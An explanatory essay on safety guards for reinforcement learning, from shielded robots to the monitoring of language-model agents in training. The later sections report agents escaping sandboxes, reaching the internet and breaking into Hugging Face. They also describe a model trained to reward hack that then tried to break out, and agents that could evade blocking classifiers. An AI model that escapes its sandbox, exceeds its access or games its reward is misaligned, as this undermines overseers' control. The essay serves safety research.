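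Suppose guard A gives a return of 80 with 10 training violations, and guard B gives 90 with 40. We can't tell which is better, because B may just have a looser threshold. If loosening A's threshold until it also has 40 violations raises its return to 95, then A is better at that level of risk. To compare them at 10 violations, we would have to tighten B's threshold. Researchers should run each guard at several thresholds and plot return against total training violations. Every method should train for the same number of steps, because violations accumulate and slow learners may catch up later, as Constrained Policy Optimization did on the Goal task.

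Thananjeyan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the block task, with ten training runs per setting. They plotted total successes and violations for several risk thresholds of Recovery RL and several penalty weights of three competing methods. Recovery RL kept violations fairly low across thresholds without losing many successes, while the other methods' results depended more on the choice of penalty weight. They varied the threshold but kept the critic's discount factor fixed. The two settings together determine how early the guard steps in, so a fuller test would vary both.

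## What makes a guard fail?

In most of the experiments where a guard prevented every violation, it had exact information about where the agent was and how it would move, which real sensors and robots rarely provide. A learned guard can also misclassify a situation, as the Road Runner classifier did when the agent waited in a corner for the Coyote. A guard whose calculations are correct can still fail if it lacks information, conditions change or its fallback policy is bad.

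### When part of the state is hidden

Suppose the toy cart is moving at speed 2, and its sensor shows only that the wall is six or seven cells away. Accelerating is safe from seven cells but makes a crash unavoidable from six. A safe shield must therefore forbid accelerating in both cases.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields on this principle. Their software tracks the *belief support*, the set of all states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, whichever of those states it is in. The designer has to specify which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

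The experiments tested the shields in six grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started. In another, it had to escape from a faster robot that it could see only at close range. Over 5,000 training episodes, unshielded agents had 3,153 violations on average, while shielded agents had none. Telling an unshielded agent its belief support, the set of states it might be in, did not make it safe, because it still had to learn which actions were dangerous by trying them. In the escape task, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving. Scanning shrank the belief support, so the shield could allow more actions.

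Nobody can write down such a list of states for a robot that works from camera images. Its guard relies on a learned summary of the images, which can't include what the camera doesn't show. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a world model that used only camera images estimated the risk of a spill at below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

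The researchers then used conformal prediction to set each guard's threshold, aiming to let through at most about 12 per cent of spills. The camera-only guard had to intervene at an estimated risk of 2 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the guard with touch. Both then let the robot spill rice in 14 per cent of trials, but calibration made up for the camera-only guard's missing information only by making it block many more safe actions. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only guard allowed pouring in 18 per cent of trials and the guard with touch in 60 per cent.

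A world model can also lose information that the camera captured. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) divided a world model's learned state space into small cells and found that almost every safe transition shared a cell with a hazard. A separate network trained only on safety labels kept safe transitions and hazards further apart. At the same rate of missed hazards, a guard using this network refused about half as many safe actions, although the advantage disappeared at the most lenient setting.

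### Late and disturbed readings

Suppose the toy cart is coasting at speed 2 and its sensor readings arrive one step late. The latest reading puts the cart seven cells from the wall, where the shield allows it to accelerate, but the cart is now only five cells away. Accelerating takes it to two cells from the wall at speed 3, too fast to stop in time. A shield that allows for the delay could work out the cart's real position from its recent actions, but not a pedestrian's, because the pedestrian may have moved in any direction.

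In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields that allow for everything that could have happened since the last reading. They assume that a pedestrian can move 1 metre every half-second. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian could be up to 3 metres from the reported position, so the shield brakes earlier.

Researchers used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, to test shields designed for delayed sensor readings. They paired the shields with a driving program they had made more reckless. The shielded car had no collisions in any of the intersection scenarios tested, and it never broke the safety rule at a pedestrian crossing. Longer delays require more computation because the shield has to account for all the actions the car has taken since the last reading. Computing the intersection shield took 13 seconds for a half-second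 delay and 167 seconds for a 1.5-second delay.

In a grid world, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. With no delay, it collected 42.5 treasures on average in 2,000 steps, and the shield intervened 91 times. With a three-step delay, it collected only 26.8, and the shield intervened 122 times. These figures show how many fewer treasures the robot collects when the shield has to account for a delay. The researchers did not test a shield that ignored the delay, so we can't tell how many collisions the remedy prevented.

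Readings can also be slightly wrong. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested how much small errors can harm agents trained with constrained reinforcement learning. In one task, a simulated car earned rewards for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost whenever it crossed one or broke the speed limit. The trained car had an average cost of 0.16 per run. When the researchers changed each observation slightly, choosing the change that would do the most damage, the average cost rose to 184.

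A second attack, which chose changes to *raise the agent's reward*, was just as harmful. The best policy within a cost budget already earns the highest reward possible within that budget, so an attack that raises its reward must also push the agent over budget. The car's reward rose from 561 to 625, so an engineer who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement.

Liu and colleagues prove that a single disturbed reading raises the expected future cost by at most

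2Lε · (p · C + γ · C/(1 − γ))

L measures how sharply the policy's choice of action changes with its observation, and ε is the largest possible disturbance. C is the highest cost of a single step, and p is the highest chance that any action leads straight to an unsafe state. The researchers conclude that a policy should keep its distance from danger, which lowers p. However, with γ = 0.99, the second term in the brackets is 99 · C, while the first is at most C, so keeping a distance lowers the bound by at most 1 per cent. Making the policy smoother has a larger effect, because halving L halves the bound.

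The best remedy tested was to attack the agent during training. In the driving task, this brought the cost under both attacks close to zero, but the reward without an attack fell by about 10 per cent. In a task where the car had to drive in a circle, the reward fell by about 40 per cent.

These attacks are a worst case, because the attacker has access to the agent's neural networks. A different attack changed the car's actions as much as possible in risky states and raised the cost only to 3.7. The agents in this study also had no guard, but a guard using the same sensors would receive the same false readings. A permissive guard lets the agent work at the edge of the safe set, where a small error is enough to cause a failure. If the toy cart's sensor reads seven cells instead of six, the shield allows the fatal acceleration. A shield can avoid this by treating each reading as a range, as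 it did with the uncertain distance of six or seven cells.

### New conditions and new dangers

Suppose the guard of a full-sized cart moving at 4 metres per second brakes as hard as possible when the cart is 4 metres from the wall. The cart stops just in time if the brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. If rain reduces this to 1.5, the cart hits the wall at 2 metres per second. An engineer who planned for rain would make the guard brake 1.3 metres earlier, even on dry days.

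Some shields stay valid when the environment changes in certain ways. Carr and colleagues prove that their shield depends only on which transitions are possible. If a floor gets more slippery and the robot's chance of sliding one cell rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the shield is still valid. It stops being valid if the robot can now slide two cells and the model allowed for only one. A shield with a risk threshold also depends on the transition probabilities, so it stays valid under fewer changes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues showed that poor estimates of these probabilities can make such a shield unsafe.

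It is harder to say which changes a learned guard can tolerate. Shithil and Liu's critic missed far more unsafe runs after they changed the scene around the robot. Few studies count the violations that get past a guard after it moves from a simulator to a physical robot.

Changing the task policy is less of a problem if the danger stays the same. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a robot arm had to handle an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The researchers used the same guard whether a person or one of two learned policies controlled the arm.

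New kinds of danger usually require a new guard, because most learned guards are trained on one fixed set of failures. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a guard that can accept a new danger while the robot is running. The user supplies an image of what to avoid, and the guard counts a state as a failure if the model rates it as similar enough to that image. This works only for dangers that an image can show, so it would not help with the opaque bottle.

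The agent's behaviour also changes as it learns, which can expose a learned guard to situations missing from its training data. *FAITH* (2026) describes a guard that keeps learning alongside the task policy. The guard also trains on old experience from unsafe and borderline situations so that it doesn't forget them.

### Removing the guard, or adding it late

An agent trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger on its own. The shielded toy cart never accelerates at six cells and speed 2, so it never learns that this leads to a crash. If the agent uses a neural network and has learned that accelerating gives a high return at seven cells, it will probably predict the same at six.

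Carr and colleagues tested what happens when the shield is removed. They trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or phased it out by gradually lowering the probability that it checked each action from 1 to 0. The table shows average violations across the six grid worlds. The paper labels these figures "per episode", but they must be totals because an episode can contain at most one violation.

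| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Agents whose shield was removed all at once had a violation in about 47 per cent of the remaining 4,000 training episodes, compared with 63 per cent of all episodes for agents that never had a shield. Phasing out the shield worked far better. The agent could make an occasional mistake and learn from the penalty while the shield still blocked most of the others. Some of the reduction during training came from the time when the shield was still partly on, but violations after training also fell from 502 to 5.

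Even so, the agents did not become perfectly safe. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield when it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. Their training runs were fairly short, and longer training could overwrite what the agents had learned, as it apparently did when Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking violations in Pong.

Adding a guard only after training can cause problems too. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested robots that had learned tasks by imitating recorded demonstrations. A guard based on a control barrier function often pushed the robot off its planned path into unfamiliar situations from which the policy struggled to recover. The researchers' own guard, which slows the robot down but keeps it on its path, had a 51 per cent higher task success rate in simulation.

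*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) compared drones trained with a guard to drones given the same guard after training. In narrow mazes, with the smallest training dataset, drones trained with the guard reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights, and drones given it afterwards did so in 60. At one bend, the guard added after training stopped the drone. The drone's observations then stayed the same, so the policy kept proposing the same action and the guard kept reducing it to zero. With larger datasets, however, the drones given the guard after training reached the goal more often.

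Many researchers avoid both problems by leaving the guard in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same guard in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. The proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* also assumes this. Engineers can also take a robot's existing controller and train it further with the guard on. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) does this for humanoid robots and gives the controller information about the guard's current limits.

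### When the fallback policy fails

A guard may detect danger in time and still choose the wrong response. In a second experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The researchers trained one guard with an ordinary camera and another that also had an infrared camera. Each guard had a fallback policy learned in its own world model.

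The guard with the infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The guard with only the ordinary camera typically intervened before the wax got too hot, but in 17 of 20 trials its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model was poor at predicting how lifting the pan affects the temperature. In one example, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the robot was lifting the pan.

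The remedy was to use the infrared camera only during training, when a new world model received ordinary images but was trained to predict the infrared images as well. Its fallback policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the guard still could not measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures.

A standard accuracy test could have hidden the problem. A simple classifier that used the ordinary camera's images correctly labelled 87 per cent of them as safe or overheated, but most of the images were safe, so a classifier could score well even if it recognised few of the overheated ones. The researchers also estimated that the ordinary camera's images removed 22 per cent of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 80 per cent for the infrared camera's.

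Fallback policies have failed in other experiments, such as the block-lifting task in Recovery RL, where the recovery policy was already in control during nearly all violations. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the guard searches for an action that its safety critic accepts and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. The fallback policy therefore acts without the critic's approval in the situations where a safe action is hardest to find. Model predictive shielding avoids this because it checks the fallback policy in advance.

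Carr and colleagues point out that a shield whose only rule is to avoid hazardous states can end up blocking every action. The agent is still safe by that rule, but a moving car can't pause until an action becomes available. Their shields therefore also require that the agent can still reach its goal, which rules out dead ends. The proof guarantees that an agent that keeps trying all the allowed actions will eventually reach the goal, but it sets no time limit.

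Rounding can also leave a shield with no action to allow. In the pedestrian-crossing simulation by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the car occasionally reached such states because the model recorded positions and speeds only in coarse steps. None of these cases led to a violation, possibly because the researchers had deliberately underestimated the car's braking power in the model, which may have left enough safety margin to absorb the rounding errors.

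### How much the tests can tell us

Most of these tests are small. Three of the six grid worlds used by Carr and colleagues have 270, 331 and 4,232 states. Results are also hard to compare across studies because researchers count violations differently. An episode in the grid worlds can have at most one violation, while costs in the driving task used by Liu and colleagues add up throughout the run and reached 184. An agent with one violation in every run has the same average as an agent with ten violations in every tenth run, but it has ten times as many failed runs.

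The right measure depends on the danger. As Kushwaha and colleagues note, exceeding a robot arm's torque limit even once can cause irreversible damage, so a low average is not enough.

Rankings also change between benchmarks. Constrained Policy Optimization did well in its original tests but worse than Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Results can differ even within one benchmark. On Safety Gymnasium, the method eventually caught up with a filtered agent on Goal but not on Circle, so whether the filter appears to help in the long run can depend on which task a study uses.

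Independent replications are hard to find, so the closest substitute is a later study that uses an older method as a baseline. SQRL's critic prevented about two thirds of the four-legged robot's falls in the original experiments, but a similar critic reduced unsafe events by only 19 to 38 per cent in Shithil and Liu's three tasks. The tasks and training data differed, so the smaller reduction doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that engineers can't count on the same improvement with a new robot.

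Tests on physical robots are usually too short to detect rare failures. The guard with the infrared camera succeeded in all 20 trials, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 80 per cent. A guard that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass a 20-trial test 98 per cent of the time. To rule out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 50 hours of robot time at one trial per minute.

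## Do these guards carry over to language-model agents in training?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to work as agents. The model receives a task, such as repairing a program or finding a fact, and writes commands that run code, open files or search the web. A grader, often another program, scores the result, and training makes the commands that led to high scores more likely. The language model is the task policy, and each command is an action. The commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that should keep them away from real systems.

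Some agents have reached real systems anyway. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. These incidents happened in tests of the models' hacking skills, but developers train models in similar sandboxes.

### The pauses of 2026

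OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it reached a public chatbot and sent it about 20 questions. OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly. As with the toy cart, a correct penalty did not prevent the violation. The pause lasted 11 days, according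 to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 31 August, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better guard.

### What changes when actions are commands

The toy cart's state consists of two numbers. A language-model agent's state includes every file, program and permission in the sandbox, plus any outside system a command can reach. A guard usually receives only the task, the earlier commands and their results, which leaves much of the state hidden from it.

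*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but the last one exposes confidential data. A guard here could wait until the last step to intervene, as long as it kept track of where the file came from, whereas the cart's guard had to intervene well before the wall.

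Hazards are also harder to label. A sensor can detect that a robot has fallen, but deleting a folder may be the task or an accident, depending on what the user asked for. When OpenAI looked back after 20 September, it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system had underrated the seriousness of some of them. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it requested had counted as a sign that it had stayed inside the sandbox, although its requests had left it.

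Developers can undo almost any mistake an agent makes inside a closed sandbox by deleting the sandbox and starting a new one, but nobody can recall a message that has reached a real server. Developers can also undo some of what the model has learned. In February, after a model had begun to *reward hack* (earn reward by fooling the grader instead of doing the task), Anthropic returned the training run to its state from three days earlier.

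A fallback policy is easier to find for a language-model agent than for a moving car, because an agent that stops sending commands usually does no further harm. Exceptions include a program it has already started or a half-finished change to a database. The stop also has to work. On 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alarm about 15 minutes after the agent got out, and a person responded three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to stop it by hand. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. An agent that sends a command every five seconds could still send seven more in that time.

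Nobody can compute the safe set for a language-model agent by listing states and actions, because even a command of 20 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^100 possible versions. Engineers can still enforce a simple rule such as "no connection to the internet", whatever the agent writes. A sandbox that enforces such a rule resembles a crude shield, and like a shield it depends on assumptions about the environment. OpenAI's safety argument for the September run relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, and the first was wrong.

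An agent that tries many ways to finish a task is also likely to come across such gaps. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models attack its sandboxes before other models train in them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) lists what these attacks found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Each discovery lets engineers close a gap, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no gaps remain.

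### DreamGuard: predicting risk from past commands

DreamGuard takes the idea of a world-model guard from games and robotics and applies it to an agent's commands. A language model with fixed weights converts the text into vectors. A much smaller network keeps a summary of everything that has happened so far and predicts how the proposed command would change that summary. From this prediction, the guard calculates one score for whether the command itself is hazardous and another for whether the run is heading towards a hazard.

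Lin and colleagues train the second score on recorded runs. The target is 1 for a hazardous command and

exp(−(k − 1)/ρ)

for a command k steps before the first hazard, up to a maximum distance. Other commands have a target of 0. With ρ = 2, the targets for the three commands before the hazard are 0.37, 0.61 and 1, in that order. The score fades with distance, much like a safety critic's discounted score, so it isn't a probability of failure either.

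The guard blocks a command if the first score is too high. It also combines this score with two running averages of the second score and puts the command on hold if the result exceeds another threshold. The averages let weak signs of danger add up over several steps.

Both thresholds come from safe runs. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5 per cent false alarms, for example, the threshold for a hold would be the 95th-lowest of the runs' peak scores. These thresholds limit only false alarms, unlike those in the earlier bottle example, which are set from recorded spills and limit missed dangers. The false-alarm limit applies only to runs like the ones used to set the thresholds.

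The guard was trained and its thresholds were set on one benchmark, SafetyDrift. It was then tested on separate SafetyDrift runs and three other benchmarks. Because the benchmarks mostly had labels only for whole runs, a language model first labelled each step and two people reviewed the labels.

| Benchmark | Main dangers | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | Risks that build up over several steps | 96.3% | 3.7% |
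| AgentDojo | Hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Direct and indirect attacks on the agent | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | Data leaks, misused passwords, unauthorised access | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The guard did much better on the benchmark it was trained on. That result may also rest on few runs, since the percentages match a test in which the guard missed one of 27 unsafe runs and raised a false alarm on one of 27 safe runs. If so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate would extend down to 81 per cent. On AgentDojo, a competing guard, AgentDoG-1.5, flagged almost the same share of unsafe runs and had a lower false-alarm rate of 19.6 per cent.

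The detection rate counts an alarm at any point in the run, so a flagged run can still include an accident. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous command in 34.8 per cent of unsafe runs. It would also have prevented the damage in runs where it stopped the hazardous command itself, so the share of accidents prevented lies between 35 and 77 per cent.

DreamGuard's clearest advantage is speed. It takes about 25 milliseconds per check, while GuardAgent, which uses a large language model to reason about each command, takes about 6 seconds. A million checks would need 7 hours of computing with DreamGuard and more than 70 days with GuardAgent, although many checks could run at the same time.

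Lin and colleagues also attached the guards to a working agent based on GPT-5.1, a finished OpenAI model. DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73 per cent and a utility rate of 90 per cent, the best combination of any guard in the test. The researchers did not test it on a model still in training. When DreamGuard blocks a command, it offers no safe replacement, so the agent may be unable to finish its task.

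### Putting a guard inside the training loop

Anthropic has put a learned guard into training. It first built a classifier for its tests that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then built a similar classifier for its higher-risk training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

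This incentive is a serious problem for learned guards, because an agent can avoid the blocking penalty by doing something dangerous that the classifier doesn't recognise, as the Road Runner agent did. Suppose 100 training runs include an escape attempt and the classifier stops 95 of them. If the agent finishes the task and earns full reward in the other five, training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in those runs. Leaving the 95 stopped runs out of the training data removes the penalty for being caught, but the agent still earns full reward for the other five.

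False alarms also matter more in training, because there are so many runs. Suppose one run in 1,000 includes a real escape attempt, and a guard performs as DreamGuard did on ASSE-Security. In a million runs, it would flag about 770 of the 1,000 dangerous runs and 98,000 harmless runs, or more than 120 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm ended the task, the model would lose the reward for almost a tenth of its harmless runs. People who check that many false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments, and those environments then stayed in use too long.

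OpenAI relies more on monitoring than on blocking. In the system it described in October, a second model reviews the agent's reasoning and commands at the end of each turn, and an investigating agent reads more of the record if the review finds something suspicious, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This can limit the damage, but the first dangerous command may already have run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about this incident when it expanded the system.

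In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running it. Anthropic's post gives no figures for how many escapes its classifier misses or how much the classifier affects the model's performance. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the guard and one without, in the same sealed environments and compare escape attempts, false alarms and completed tasks.

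A guard also does not remove the cause of a behaviour that the reward itself encourages. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn reward. In later simulations, where another language model played the computer systems, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. In the spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and it reused them only after fixing them. Even so, Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly its models could behave.

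### What OpenAI would require before training continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI says that equal rigour is difficult for AI and calls them a goal to work towards.

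The guidelines cover the training itself as well as the sandbox. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, and graders should not have access to the model's written reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If graders could see the reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors could no longer rely on it. Developers should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, and store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them.

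IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time, training would pause automatically. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a person acknowledged the alarm within minutes. The person who reads the alarm also needs the authority and the means to stop the run.

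OpenAI has since resumed training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that frontier models should train without live internet access and that each stage of development requires a safety review. The company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how a model will behave.

Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the first level's criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
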